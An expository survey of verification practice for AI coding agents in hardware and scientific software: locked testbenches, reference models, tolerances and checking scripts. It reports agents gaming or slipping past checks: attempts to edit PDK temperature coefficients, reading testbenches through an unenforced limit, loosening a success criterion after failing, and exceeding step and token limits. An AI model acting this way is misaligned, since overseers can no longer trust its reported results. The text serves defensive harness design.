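The 6G project relied mainly on an instruction. Mittag and colleagues wanted detectors, which are programs that recover transmitted data from a noisy radio signal, to run on a commercial chip with very little memory. Their agent wrote the detectors and optimised them in the chip's assembly language. Most of the evaluation code came from an earlier research framework, which the team pinned to one version and imported without changes. The framework simulated the radio channel, encoded the data and measured the error rate, so the agent supplied only the detector. One command scored each candidate and printed SUCCESS, the error rate and the number of clock cycles on the first line of its output.

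The team told the agent never to edit the evaluators, but the paper describes no barrier that would have stopped an edit. Anyone could later compare the files with the pinned originals. The agent ran the tests itself, and the main protection against a fabricated pass is that the team checked the reported figures against source code, tests and archived measurements.

The agent also wrote the reference model for each detector and derived the expected outputs from it, so a design could have passed only because its tests were weak. The team therefore compared the agent's models of the four standard detectors with the framework's own versions on identical inputs. The team allowed a typical deviation of up to 2%, and the models stayed below one part in a million.

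Mittag and colleagues used the framework's error-rate test unmodified and froze it before the work began, so that no agent could tune the test that would score it. The test was too coarse to show whether a new detector designed by the agent was more accurate than the one it was meant to improve on. The new detector's measured error rate, relative to a standard detector, was 0.51, and the older one's was 0.56. The uncertainty was about 0.15 either way, so the team claimed only that the new detector was faster and about as accurate. Engineers should check that a test can detect the differences that will matter before they freeze it.

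CLOSER-Bench has stronger protection. Its manifests lock the testbenches, reference models, tool scripts and ready-made programs, and the final evaluator rebuilds the design from the agent's source with clean copies of the scripts. It also varies conditions the agent has not seen, such as the width of a data bus. A wrapper around the tools counts every simulation, so there is a record of whether the simulator ran. So far Zhou and colleagues have completed only a pilot of ten tasks, and the final evaluator for their main design is unfinished. The pilot shows that such a harness can be built with open-source tools, but it does not measure how many false successes the harness prevents.

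Zeng and colleagues go further and treat the agent's program as potentially hostile. After each step, the system copies the workspace into a separate container, where the verifier ignores any compiled program and builds a new one from source. The new program runs under a restricted account that can't read the expected outputs or write to the score file. Before calculating the score, the verifier ends every process belonging to the agent's code. The team also attacked its own verifiers during development and added a check for each attack that succeeded.

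In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), the verifier receives only the circuit from the agent. The benchmark has 50 tasks in which an agent designs an analog circuit, such as an amplifier, from individual transistors. The simulation relies on a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describe the transistors a particular factory can make. An agent that can edit the PDK can have its circuit simulated with better transistors than the factory can make. During an adversarial review, the benchmark's team found attempts to change the PDK's temperature coefficients, which set how the components respond to heat. The team then strengthened the isolation, and the verifier now uses its own protected copies of the PDK and the tests.

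The submitted file also needs checking, because a circuit description can contain idealised components that no factory could produce. The verifier first confirms that the circuit has the required connections and uses only permitted components, then measures it. Agents can see every specification but not the test files. A circuit must pass all of its electrical checks, which number from 11 to 2,083 depending on the task.

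The team ran 2,250 attempts with these protections. The verifier rejected 24 circuits (1.1%) as illegal, and another 1,364 failed the electrical tests. Some of the 24 may have been honest mistakes, so the 1.1% is not a rate of cheating. It also doesn't measure how many agents would have altered the PDK if that had still worked.

### RTL projects that keep the model away from the check

A smaller step is to let the model write the testbench's inputs but not its pass or fail conditions, so that it cannot loosen them. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) describes VeriRefine, in which a language model reads the specification and writes only the test inputs. A fixed script then connects these inputs to the new design and, on one of the benchmarks, to a reference design known to be correct. The model can still choose inputs that miss a fault, and an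 engineer with a new design usually has no correct version to compare it with.

*Silinx* (2026) comes closest to an ordinary hardware project built around an outside check. Silinx is a teaching tool for FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can reconfigure. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the program, its tests and its documentation. Silinx has to produce the same configuration file, byte for byte, as ISE, an established design tool for the same chips, and according to the paper "a failing comparison cannot be argued away". Changes enter the main version only after they pass the automatic checks and a person reviews them, so a reviewer would see an edited test.

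Exact comparison suits this project because ISE already does what Silinx is meant to do. The paper argues for it but doesn't count false successes before and after. The 6G and analog teams also didn't run the same agents with and without protection. For now, the best evidence that locking the tests changes an agent's behaviour comes from software experiments such as *ImpossibleBench*.

### A read boundary that was not enforced

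GateTruth includes eight tasks in which an agent must improve a working circuit, for instance by making it smaller or removing an unintended memory element. Bhadra ran seven models on each task, 56 runs in all. The agents could read a file, overwrite the one design file, run the checks and signal that they were done, but they had no general command line. If an agent changed the testbench, the timing requirements or any other protected file, the harness disqualified the run.

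As described, the protocol also let agents read files only in the design folder, which would have hidden the testbench from them. After the runs, Bhadra found that the harness had never enforced this limit. The reading tool blocked files outside an agent's workspace but opened any file inside it, including the testbench.

Bhadra then went through all 56 transcripts and found five occasions on which a model had read a testbench.

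| Model | Task | Times read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Make a filter smaller | 2 | Not achieved |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Share access fairly between several requesters | 1 | Achieved |
| GPT-5 | Make a multiplier meet a faster clock | 1 | Not achieved |
| GPT-5 | Correct how a bus writes individual bytes | 1 | Achieved |

These were the public testbenches, which contain only a basic test. The harness added the hidden test inputs at scoring time and never placed them in the workspace, so no agent saw the tests that decided its result. Even so, one of the two successes was the only task GPT-5 completed, and the other was one of Sonnet's three. Bhadra has no evidence that reading the testbench helped, but cannot rule it out.

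The disqualification rule could not have caught this, because reading a file does not change it. Only the transcripts showed it. Keeping the hidden inputs out of the workspace limited the damage, because that protection did not depend on the reading tool. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which agents write verifiers, separates information in a similar way. The code that generates a verifier never loads the code that scores it, so the agent has no way to get the correct answers.

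GateTruth's boundary was also too tight in that the agents received no list of files and had to guess their names. They tried to read a file 110 times and succeeded 30 times. In 38 of the 56 runs the agent read no files, and in 21 of those it never tried. The low scores on these tasks may therefore be partly because agents could not find the design they were supposed to improve.

The harness also failed to stop the agent from exceeding its token limit in 31 runs, and it recorded no overrun for one of them, GPT-5's only success.

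Bhadra has since restricted the reading tool to the design folder and repeated the reads that had succeeded before, which the tool now blocks. The agents also receive a list of the design files. But Bhadra has not repeated the 56 runs, and nobody can score the original designs again because the harness deleted each temporary workspace without saving a copy or a hash of the submitted circuit, both of which it now saves.

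### Testing the boundary itself

A description of a boundary can be wrong, so Davidovich and colleagues test theirs before every run, before the agent is present. Some probes attempt a forbidden action directly, and others try to get around the restriction, for instance by starting another program. A third group confirms that permitted actions still work. If a required probe fails, they discard the environment, start a new one, and do not count the failure against the agent. A probe that tried to open a testbench would have exposed GateTruth's missing restriction before the first run, and one that tried to find the design file would have exposed the missing list.

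The harness for the adder could start with tests like these:

| Test | Required result |
|---|---|
| Write to `tb.v` in `/judge` from the agent's account | Refused |
| Read `expected.txt` from the agent's account and from `runner` | Refused |
| Read and change `adder.v` from the agent's account | Allowed |
| Submit a changed `tb.v` along with a wrapping adder | Fail, with the changed file ignored |
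| Submit an empty `adder.v` | Fail |
| Submit a correct saturating adder | Pass |

The rows with faulty submissions are negative controls, meaning cases that the check must reject. *Veritas* automates one such control by running each new verifier on a candidate known to be wrong, such as the project before any work has been done. If the verifier accepts it, the agent has to rewrite the verifier.

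The last row is just as important, because a locked harness can also reject correct work. Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solutions under their strictest policy, and only 50 of the 89 still passed. They wrote new solutions for another 32 tasks and found the remaining seven impossible under the policy. They also found five checks that tested for details the tasks had never required. In one case, the agents had built a working tool in a folder they were allowed to use, but the check searched a folder they could not write to. None of the 36 attempts passed at first, but 81% did after the team corrected the check.

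## Building the expected outputs and checking script for a hardware design

Locking a harness prevents changes to its expected outputs, even wrong ones, so the engineer needs a trustworthy source for them before the agent starts. The engineer also needs to take care with the checking script.

### Where expected outputs come from

The most flexible source of expected outputs is an executable reference model, which computes the required output for any input. For the saturating adder, the Python expression `min(a + b, 255)` is a complete model, and running it on all 65,536 input pairs produces a complete table. Larger designs have too many possible inputs for a complete table, but the engineer can still run the model on any input that seems worth testing.

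Published test vectors are lists of inputs and correct outputs, usually from the body that wrote the standard. Nobody on the project helped write them, so they are unlikely to repeat the project's misreadings of the standard. But the list is finite, and its inputs may never reach the part of the design that is wrong.

An engineer who is replacing a circuit can also use the earlier version as the oracle, although this cannot reveal errors in that version. An easy way to test such a harness is to compare the trusted design with itself, which should always produce a match. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025), which describes a model that writes Verilog, reports that in this test, testbenches from the project's automatic generator wrongly failed 0.3% of the designs, while those written by the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrongly failed 7.6%.

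*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which the difference between a list of vectors and a model mattered. Over six months, Claude Code helped the team build an FPGA circuit for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards meant to resist quantum computers. Two parties use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. An ML-DSA signer generates candidate signatures until one stays within certain limits, so the number of attempts depends on the message.

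The signing circuit passed all its known-answer tests, which compare outputs with stored correct ones, even though it decided whether to accept a candidate signature before the last one or two numbers had arrived from memory. For one message it accepted the fifth candidate, where a correct signer would have continued to the eighth. None of the stored messages triggered this fault, but a long test with randomised operations did, producing a signature that failed verification. More stored answers would have exposed the fault only by luck, whereas a reference model can supply the correct signature for any message the engineer tries.

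### Fixing the oracle before accepting any RTL

The first rule in Park and colleagues' protocol is to have an executable reference before writing any RTL. No design went on to a hardware build until its simulated output matched a Python reference byte for byte.

Expected outputs are best written before the design, because those written afterward tend to copy its errors. For example, if an agent's adder wraps on overflow when the specification forbids it, and the agent saves that adder's outputs as the reference table, every later version that wraps will pass. With a table written beforehand, a mismatch is treated as a design error until someone shows from the specification that the table is wrong.

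This rule also makes it less important who wrote the RTL. The agent succeeded in 166 of 232 logged tasks (72%), and about half of the tasks with editing records needed a human correction. The finished circuit still matched the reference on all six operations: generating keys for each standard, wrapping a shared secret, unwrapping it, signing, and verifying.

Exact comparison suits cryptography because one wrong bit makes an output useless, whereas scientific code usually needs a numerical tolerance. Because key generation starts from a random seed, exact comparison requires giving the circuit and the reference the same seed.

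*From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how largely the same team then moved the design to a faster card. Their oracle combined public reference implementations with the team's own models. The testbenches checked each module against the oracle's intermediate values as well as its final output, which helps to locate an error in a long calculation.

A reference model is a program and can contain errors, so the team tested theirs on 285 test cases from NIST, the US standards institute. It passed all of them, but the team ran them late in the project. If the model had failed, every earlier match would have been with a faulty reference, so this check should come before the first comparison.

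The card could run only 85 of the 285 cases, and it passed all 85. Another 20 tested keys in the host software. The remaining 180 covered signing and verification, but none had the form the card accepts, a 32-byte message with no additional context. The team therefore made 484 known answers for signatures in the card's format, and two independent implementations agreed on them. The card had to produce 121 signatures and verify another 363. Of those 363, 121 were valid, and the card had to reject the rest because they had a changed message or the wrong key.

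A reference can also follow the wrong edition of a standard. For most of the earlier project, Park and colleagues' Python models used a format from before the final standard. The circuit agreed with the models, but its signatures were 3,293 bytes long instead of the 3,309 that the final standard requires. The team later updated the models and the circuit and reran every test. The engineer may therefore have to correct even a fixed oracle. The harness should record which edition of the specification its expected outputs follow, and any change to those outputs should trigger a full rerun.

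### Fixed and independent are different properties

A fixed testbench is independent only if its expected outputs do not depend on the agent's reading of the specification. In the earlier cryptography project, the agent that wrote the RTL also maintained the Python reference, so the reference was not independent even though it came first. Dilithium-py, a separate implementation of the standard, provided an outside comparison for the final signature format.

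The AIVRIL2 flow, described by ul Islam, Sami and colleagues (2024) in *EDA-Aware RTL Generation with Large Language Models*, used a testbench that was fixed but not independent. A language model wrote the testbench first. The same model then wrote the RTL from the user's request and the testbench, and revised the RTL until every test passed or it ran out of attempts. The testbench stayed the same throughout, so the model could not weaken a test that its design had failed.

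ul Islam and colleagues call this an unbiased evaluation of each version. It does hold every version to the same standard, but that standard comes from one model's reading of the request. If the model overlooks the word "saturating", a correct adder fails, and the feedback tells the model to revise it until it wraps.

The final scores came from the testbenches of a public benchmark with 156 problems. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the flow raised the share of correct Verilog designs from 60% to 77%. All the designs compiled, but 23% failed the benchmark's tests. Some of these may have passed the frozen testbench, while others may have run out of attempts. Newer models would score higher, but a misreading frozen into the testbench would have the same effect.

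Freezing a testbench also preserves simple mistakes. *VHDLSuite* (2026), a project that translates Verilog benchmarks into another hardware language, describes a case where a model wrote a correct 64-bit counter but a faulty testbench, which read the output on the wrong clock edge and contained a wrong expected value. Over four rounds, the model repaired the testbench without changing the counter's logic, and mismatches fell from four to zero. If the first testbench had been frozen, the correct counter could never have passed. *VHDLSuite* suggests computing expected values with an algorithm where possible, instead of listing them by hand.

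Independent testbenches can also be wrong. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* reports that its system, VeriRefine, failed six benchmark problems, and attributes three of the failures to contradictions between the specification and the benchmark's testbench. In one, the testbench required a signal exchange that the specification never mentions. An independent testbench makes such disagreements visible, but the engineer then has to use the specification to resolve them.

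### Letting the model write inputs without writing the verdict

*AutoBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early system for generating testbenches, separated the inputs from the checks. A language model wrote a driver in Verilog and a checker in Python. The driver applied inputs to the design and wrote the signals to a text file without checking them. The checker read the file, computed the expected outputs and compared them with the design's outputs.

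The model wrote both parts without seeing the design, because Qiu and colleagues feared that errors in the design would mislead it. They also argued that Python differs enough from Verilog that the same coding mistake is less likely in both. This should help with slips such as losing the ninth bit of a sum, but it does little for a misread specification, because a model can repeat the misreading in any language.

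On the first attempt, 96% of the testbenches compiled, but only 51% accepted a correct design. Xu and colleagues report that the overall pass rate rose from 52% with AutoBench to 70% with CorrectBench and 72% with ConfiBench, its two successors. The *DVBench* results suggest that models have improved since, although *DVBench* used different tasks and let agents run their testbenches against a correct design.

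VeriRefine gives the model less control by having it write only the test inputs. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* describes how the model first writes a test plan from the specification alone. The plan includes normal and unusual cases, an explicit sequence of 8 to 15 clock cycles, and a longer pseudo-random sequence. The model then turns the plan into a module that drives the inputs but does not connect to the design.

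A deterministic script builds the rest of the harness. If a correct reference design is available, the harness compares the new design's outputs with the reference design's once per clock cycle. It logs each mismatch and continues, so the engineer can see whether a fault affects one case or many. If no reference design is available, the harness can use outputs from a reference model instead.

One precaution against missing inputs is to let the model add inputs but not remove any. *VeriBugBench* (2026), a collection of faulty circuits for testing debugging tools, does this by keeping each project's original testbench and adding a block of model-written inputs. For the adder, the engineer could lock the four original pairs and let the agent add any number of others.

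### A checking script for an adder with a clock

The adder so far produces its result immediately, but many circuits need several clock cycles and have no new result in some of them. Suppose the adder now has a clock, a reset and an output, `out_valid`, which is 1 whenever `y` holds a new result. The testbench sends the same four pairs. After the reset, it logs `out_valid` and `y` once per cycle, and it prints `END` when it finishes.

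The testbench should read the outputs halfway through the cycle, on the falling edge of the clock. The adder's registers change on the rising edge, so a reading taken then could return either the old value or the new one. VeriRefine also compares outputs on the falling edge, after a short delay.

The checking script then works as follows. `FAIL` records a failure and stops the script.

```text
TOTAL = 4                              # written into the harness by hand
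expected = lines of expected.txt
log      = lines of outputs.txt

if the simulator timed out or reported an error:  FAIL
if expected does not have TOTAL lines:            FAIL
if the last line of log is not "END":             FAIL

compared = 0
for each line of log before "END":
    read out_valid and y as text
    if out_valid is "0":                    skip this line
    if out_valid is not "1":                FAIL    # unknown
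    if compared equals TOTAL:               FAIL    # extra result
    if y differs from expected[compared]:   FAIL
    add 1 to compared

if compared is not TOTAL:                   FAIL    # missing result
PASS
```

The script can reach `PASS` only on its last line, after exactly four successful comparisons. With the wrapping adder, the log might look like this:

| Cycle | `out_valid` | `y` | What the script does |
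|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Skips the line |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Compares with 0: match |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | Compares with 50: match |
| 4 | 0 | 50 | Skips the line |
| 5 | 1 | 255 | Compares with 255: match |
| 6 | 1 | 44 | Compares with 255: fail |

If the script compared every line instead, it would treat the idle values in cycles 1 and 4 as results and reject even a correct adder.

A script that matches results by `out_valid` ignores delay, which is right if the specification leaves the timing open. One of VeriRefine's six failures involved a circuit that collects eight bits and then signals that its output is ready. The specification allowed the signal either in the cycle of the eighth bit or one cycle later, but the benchmark accepted only the later timing. A script that matched results by the ready signal could have accepted both. If the specification fixes the delay, the log also needs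 cycle numbers, and the script has to check them.

Shifting the two sets of outputs until they line up is riskier, because in a harness for a new design it could hide a result that arrives one cycle late. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) shifts outputs this way to allow for minor timing differences, but it is a tool that looks for faults in simulators by running the same circuit in several of them.

### An unknown value that passes the comparison

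In Verilog, a signal can have the value X as well as 0 or 1. Sutherland explains in *I'm Still In Love With My X!* that X means the simulator cannot predict whether the real circuit would hold 0 or 1. Registers usually start a simulation as X and stay X until a reset or a known input sets them.

Suppose the agent stores the adder's maximum in a register but forgets to set it:

```verilog
reg [7:0] limit;                       // never set, so it stays X
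always @(posedge clk)
  y <= sum[8] ? limit : sum[7:0];      // sum has nine bits
```

The first three pairs do not overflow, so their results are correct. For 200 + 100, the ninth bit is 1 and `y` becomes X. A testbench that does its own checking in Verilog might contain either of these lines:

```verilog
if (y != 8'd255)  errors = errors + 1;
if (y !== 8'd255) errors = errors + 1;
```

The first line misses the fault and the second catches it.

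| Value of `y` | `y != 255` | Error counted? | `y !== 255` | Error counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 0 | No | 0 | No |
| 44 | 1 | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| X | X | No | 1 | Yes |

Comparing an unknown value (X) with 255 using `!=` gives an unknown result. Under the 2001 Verilog standard, quoted in DeepChip's *ESNUG 495 Item 6* (2011), an `if` statement treats an unknown condition as false, so the error count stays at zero. The `!==` operator treats X as a value in its own right, so its result is never X, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to use ==? in system verilog*.

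The `!==` operator belongs in the testbench, not the design. AMD's *Evaluating Expressions* (2023) notes that the company's synthesis tool treats `!==` as `!=`, because a real circuit has no X to detect.

The text-based script above avoids the problem because the letter `x` in the log differs from `255`. A script that discards any line it cannot read as a number would lose the result, but the final count would show that one is missing. Copying `y` into a variable that can hold only 0s and 1s is more dangerous, because SystemVerilog, Verilog's successor, then turns each X into a 0, and the check passes if the expected output is 0.

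Even `!==` treats two X values as a match, which can happen when the oracle is an earlier Verilog design. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* accepts such matches and gives a separate verdict of "unknown" when only one simulator reports a known value. That is reasonable for comparing simulators, but a harness that decides whether to accept a design should reject X in any result that `out_valid` marks as ready, even if the oracle also has X there.

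Some unknown values never reach an output. Sutherland gives the example of a counter whose "load" input nobody has connected. The simulator treats the unknown condition as false, so the simulated counter keeps counting correctly, while a real chip might load an arbitrary number. A script that compares only the count cannot detect this, so the engineer also has to check for unconnected inputs and unknown values inside the design. In the first cryptography project, tables in memory that started as X were one of two problems that Park and colleagues had to fix before the card produced its first correct result. One of their rules was that every change had to run in simulation without X values before they built the hardware.

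### An empty file with no mismatches

A Python script can report a false pass in an even simpler way. These two lines look reasonable:

```python
mismatches = sum(o != e for o, e in zip(outputs, expected))
print("PASS" if mismatches == 0 else "FAIL")
```

The function `zip` pairs each output with its expected value and stops when the shorter list ends. With the four expected values for the adder, the result depends on how much of the wrapping design's output reached the file:

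| Outputs in the file | Comparisons | Mismatches | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 50, 255, 44 | 4 | 1 | FAIL |
| 0, 50, 255 | 3 | 0 | PASS |
| None | 0 | 0 | PASS |

When a shell command sends the simulator's output to `outputs.txt`, the shell creates an empty file before the simulator starts, so the file's existence doesn't show that a test ran. A clocked adder that never sets `out_valid` to 1 also leaves the script with no outputs to compare, because the script skips every line. The design can also contain `$finish`, a Verilog command that ends the simulation without reporting an error. The missing `END` line exposes that case, and the harness can also reject any design that contains the command.

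The script takes `TOTAL` from a number in the harness because comparing the lengths of the two files is not enough. If the reference model crashes and leaves `expected.txt` empty, both files have zero lines and the lengths agree. For random tests, the engineer can fix the number of inputs in advance and use that number as `TOTAL`.

Before trusting the script, the engineer should run it on logs it must reject: an empty log, one that stops after three results, one with an extra result, and one with X in place of 255. In their second project, Park and colleagues required a negative control of this kind for every automatic check because "a test can pass because it never looks". They also inserted faults into the design itself, since the testbench's inputs may miss most faults even if the script rejects bad logs.

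## Fixing the reference and the tolerance for scientific code

Just recompiling a correct scientific program can change the last digits of its output. The program would then fail an exact comparison, so the engineer has to choose a tolerance and fix both it and the reference before the agent starts.

### Why correct programs disagree

A computer usually stores a number to about 16 significant digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, (10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, while (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) + 1 gives 1. Rounding errors in real programs are usually much smaller but have the same cause.

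Compilers and processors often choose the order of operations. *Valori* (2025), a paper on reproducible memory for AI systems, describes two common cases. Some processors compute a × b + c with one rounding step instead of two. Compilers also split long sums into parts that the processor adds side by side, and the split depends on the processor. In a parallel program, the order can change between runs. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) warns that this variation can seriously affect correctness testing.

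Some systems also amplify small differences. If a difference of 10<sup>−15</sup> doubles at every time step, it grows to about 1 after 50 steps. Two correct weather simulations can therefore agree closely at first and later show storms in different places, so a tolerance that suits the first few steps is too strict for the end of the run.

### Choosing the tolerance

A tolerance should be larger than the differences between correct programs and smaller than the effect of a real mistake. In *GPUPhysBench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) tested both limits for a benchmark of 50 physics programs that agents write for GPUs. To test the lower limit, they rebuilt every reference with fused multiply-add switched off, which changes the rounding almost everywhere. In the 45 tasks that compare outputs with a reference, the resulting error was typically about 1% of the tolerance and never more than 18%.

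They then planted 36 plausible mistakes in nine of the references, such as a missing term or a flipped sign, and all 36 failed. Some came close to passing. A solver that stopped too early had an error of only 1.07 times the tolerance on the public inputs, though 3.4 times on the hidden ones. Reversing gravity in a fluid simulation produced an error of only 1.7 times the tolerance, because gravity has little effect in a single step.

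The choice of which quantity to compare matters as much as the size of the tolerance. Suppose a particle 1,000 metres from the origin should move 1 millimetre but moves 2. Its position is wrong by one part in a million, but its movement is wrong by 100%. Sun and colleagues therefore compare movements. An inaccurate reference can also use up the tolerance. In one fluid task, every submission had a measured error of at least 0.53 times the tolerance on the hidden inputs because the reference calculation had stopped early. A more accurate reference would have left more of the tolerance for the errors of correct programs.

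Engineers can also check how much the verdicts depend on the exact tolerance. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) reports that doubling the tolerances changed 8% of 96 verdicts and halving them changed 12%. In *GPUPhysBench*, no submission compared with a reference output had an error between 0.6 and 2.2 times its tolerance, so any tolerance in that range would have given the same verdicts.

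An agent that is allowed to loosen the tolerance can decide whether its own code passes. An agent log in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, shows how this can happen openly. The agent's plan required a scaled-down simulation to reproduce a published value of 1.106 to within 0.35. The simulation gave 0.256, and the agent recorded a failure. It then switched to a weaker criterion that used only the trend and the order of the results. That may have been a reasonable scientific decision, but a harness outside the agent's control would have returned a failure and left a person to decide whether to accept the weaker criterion.

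The script also has to apply the tolerance to the file the agent delivers. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) describes an agent that solved its simulation correctly but exported the result in a format that dropped some of the digits. The agent ran several checks, but never checked the result against the eight significant figures the task required.

Most scripts combine a relative limit with an absolute one, because a relative error becomes meaningless when the expected value is close to zero. The absolute limit must be smaller than the expected values, which it was not in the vibration test that Hamdi and colleagues examined. An output of all zeros is a useful negative control, because the script should reject it.

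A failed calculation can also produce NaN, short for "not a number", which behaves much like the unknown value X in Verilog:

```python
if abs(got - want) > tol: errors += 1         # misses NaN
if not abs(got - want) <= tol: errors += 1    # catches NaN
```

Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so the first line counts no error. Sun and colleagues reject NaN and infinite values before they apply any tolerance.

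### Perturb, then match

When an agent translates an existing program, the original can supply the expected outputs. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering*, had agents translate parts of MCFM, a program that simulates particle collisions, from Fortran to C++. MCFM has its own benchmarks, but a benchmark can match perfectly without running the new file. The test therefore has two parts:

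1. Perturb the translated file on purpose and confirm that the benchmark result changes.
2. Restore the file and confirm that the result matches the reference within a fixed tolerance.

Suppose the benchmark value is 12.345 and the translated file computes one of its factors. Multiplying that factor by 1.1 should change the value. If it doesn't, the benchmark either never calls the file or still uses the old Fortran version, and a match in the second part would not show that the translation is correct.

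| Result changes after the perturbation? | Restored file matches? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Verified |
| Yes | No | Failed |
| No | Yes | Translated but not verified |

The last label keeps untested files out of the count of successes. A script sets the status, and the workflow stores the agent's own report separately.

The first part shows that a file affects the result, but not that every line does. A file with ten branches can pass even if the benchmark runs only one of them, as long as the perturbation is in that branch. The perturbation should also push the result outside the tolerance. If it changes only the fifteenth digit and the tolerance allows errors in the tenth, the benchmark would accept a real mistake of the same size.

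One file in the study shows why the "unverified" label is useful. The Fortran original defined four levels of numerical precision that more than 200 other files use. Some runs translated these as C++ number types, others as plain integers such as 4, 8, 10 and 16. The two versions are incompatible, yet both passed every benchmark because the translated code never referred to the definitions. Perturbing the definitions could not have changed a result either, so the file belonged among the unverified ones until a person decided what it should contain.

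Dhruv and colleagues ran the task 14 times from the same starting point of 445 candidate files, and each run translated between 3 and 16 of them. People wrote the specification and approved finished groups of files, and the agents were supposed to read the specification and approvals but not change them. One of the two agent programs enforced its limits in software. The other relied on prompt instructions for its limits, including the ban on editing the approvals, and one of its agents took 67 steps in a phase with a limit of 30.

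### Testing a climate model at three scales

A benchmark of the whole program does little to locate an error. In *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent*, Ren, Shimokawabe and Yashiro (2026) therefore started with single routines when porting the climate model NICAM. Claude Code turned about 140,000 lines of Fortran into 35,000 lines of C++, one module at a time.

Before the agent translated a routine, the team recorded the routine's inputs and outputs during a Fortran run. A test then ran the new version on the same inputs. The new outputs had to match the recorded ones to a relative error of 10<sup>−13</sup> or an absolute error of 10<sup>−12</sup>, and many agreed to about 10<sup>−15</sup>. Some intermediate quantities are so sensitive to rounding that correct code would exceed these limits. The team documented those exceptions and applied strict limits to the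 routines that used the quantities.

At each milestone, a person also compared the model with the original over 30 or 60 time steps, which is short enough for a direct comparison but long enough to include start-up and data exchange between routines. One of these runs showed a consistent error in the heat radiation reaching the ground, although every routine had passed its own test. The complete model has to reconstruct the surface temperature when it starts, and the agent had not translated that step. The routine tests missed this because they supplied the correct temperature from the recording.

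Over longer periods, chaos makes a step-by-step comparison meaningless, so Ren and colleagues compared two groups of simulations. They ran each version 100 times for ten simulated days. Each run began with random temperature changes of at most 10<sup>−10</sup> degrees, and the two versions used the same 100 starting states. For each of 59 quantities, the score of a run is its distance from the Fortran average in standard deviations:

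z = (value from the new version − Fortran mean) / Fortran standard deviation

Suppose the Fortran runs average 3.00 mm of rain a day with a standard deviation of 0.02 mm. A C++ run with 3.03 mm scores (3.03 − 3.00) / 0.02 = 1.5, which is ordinary variation. A run with 3.10 mm scores 5, which should almost never happen if the two versions behave alike.

In both versions, 95.3% of the 5,900 scores lay within 2 standard deviations. The team compared each Fortran run with the other 99. The close agreement is good evidence against a large error, but a small one might barely change the overall percentage. If a bug raised one quantity by one standard deviation in every run, and the scores followed a bell curve, about 84% of that quantity's scores would still lie within 2 standard deviations, and the overall percentage would fall by only about 0.2 percentage points. Ren and colleagues also compared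 the distributions for each quantity separately, which makes such a shift easier to detect. An engineer using this test to pass or fail code should decide beforehand how large a shift counts as a failure.

The team kept the ensemble test outside the agent's loop of translating, testing and revising, so the agent could not adjust each routine until the ensemble looked right. But the test was not independent of the agent, because Claude Code also helped to build the tools for it and analyse its results.

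### Identical digits in GAMESS

A rewritten program can avoid rounding differences by performing the same operations in the same order as the original. Shen, Sosonkina and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *An Agentic Workflow for Legacy HPC Modernization*, using agents to convert 56,448 lines of GAMESS, a quantum-chemistry package, from Fortran 77 to Fortran 2008. The rules forbade any change to the arithmetic, and the team compiled the code with few optimisations. The printed energies had to match to the last digit, so there was no tolerance that anyone could loosen.

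Each of the 12 converted files went through 51 test calculations, and the chemical results differed in none of the 612 runs. The files also passed the GAMESS maintainers' test suite, which compares results with its own expected values and does allow a tolerance.

Agents did most of the checking. They wrote small test programs, chose difficult cases and recorded the reference outputs from the old code. These tests missed the most serious conversion error because they never reached the affected code. The old code stored packed integers in a variable declared as a real number, and the agent kept the declaration, which corrupted the integers. The first full calculation exposed the error by returning an energy of −61.29 instead of the reference value of −37.17. An agent then restored one original subroutine at a time until it found the cause, and added a rule to check later files for the same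 problem.

Another fault, which was harder to find, affected three files. The agents had built both the old and the new version without a compiler setting that the full program needs, so both outputs were wrong in the same way and matched. The fault was found only when the project standardised its build settings. Shen and colleagues note that a comparison cannot detect an error in the procedure that produces both sides. At least one reference should therefore come from outside that procedure, as the maintainers' expected values did.

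The checking tools also had faults. One script ignores run times when it compares outputs, but it did not recognise one time format, so it reported correct runs as failures. That error was harmless, but a filter that ignored too much could hide a wrong energy. Even an exact comparison therefore depends on the script selecting the right values to compare.

### A developer's approval in ORB5X

Sadr, Lanti and colleagues (2026) relied more on human review in *ORB5X*. They used several coding agents to translate ORB5, a program that simulates hot plasma in fusion devices, from Fortran to C++. A developer reviewed each change and normally kept it only if the numerical agreement with the Fortran version stayed the same or improved.

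The developers first ran the tests on a single processor, where errors in indexing or in the order of operations are easiest to isolate. They then added more processors to test the exchange of data, and finally repeated the tests on one and then several graphics processors. In three complete plasma simulations, the electric and magnetic fields matched those from the original code almost to machine precision.

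A rule of "no worse than before" suits unfinished code that cannot yet match the reference, but it is weaker than a fixed limit. The team accepted a change if either the number of discrepancies or the size of the error fell. A change could pass by removing four tiny discrepancies even if it made a fifth much larger. The complete simulations at the end guard against this, at least for the features they use.

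The four projects leave different things to trust:

| Project | Agreement required | Who accepts the work | What remains to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCFM | Benchmark value within a fixed tolerance | A person, after a script has checked each file | That one perturbation represents the whole file |
| NICAM | Close agreement for routines and similar statistics for long runs | A person at each milestone | The choice of recorded inputs, and test tools that an agent helped to write |
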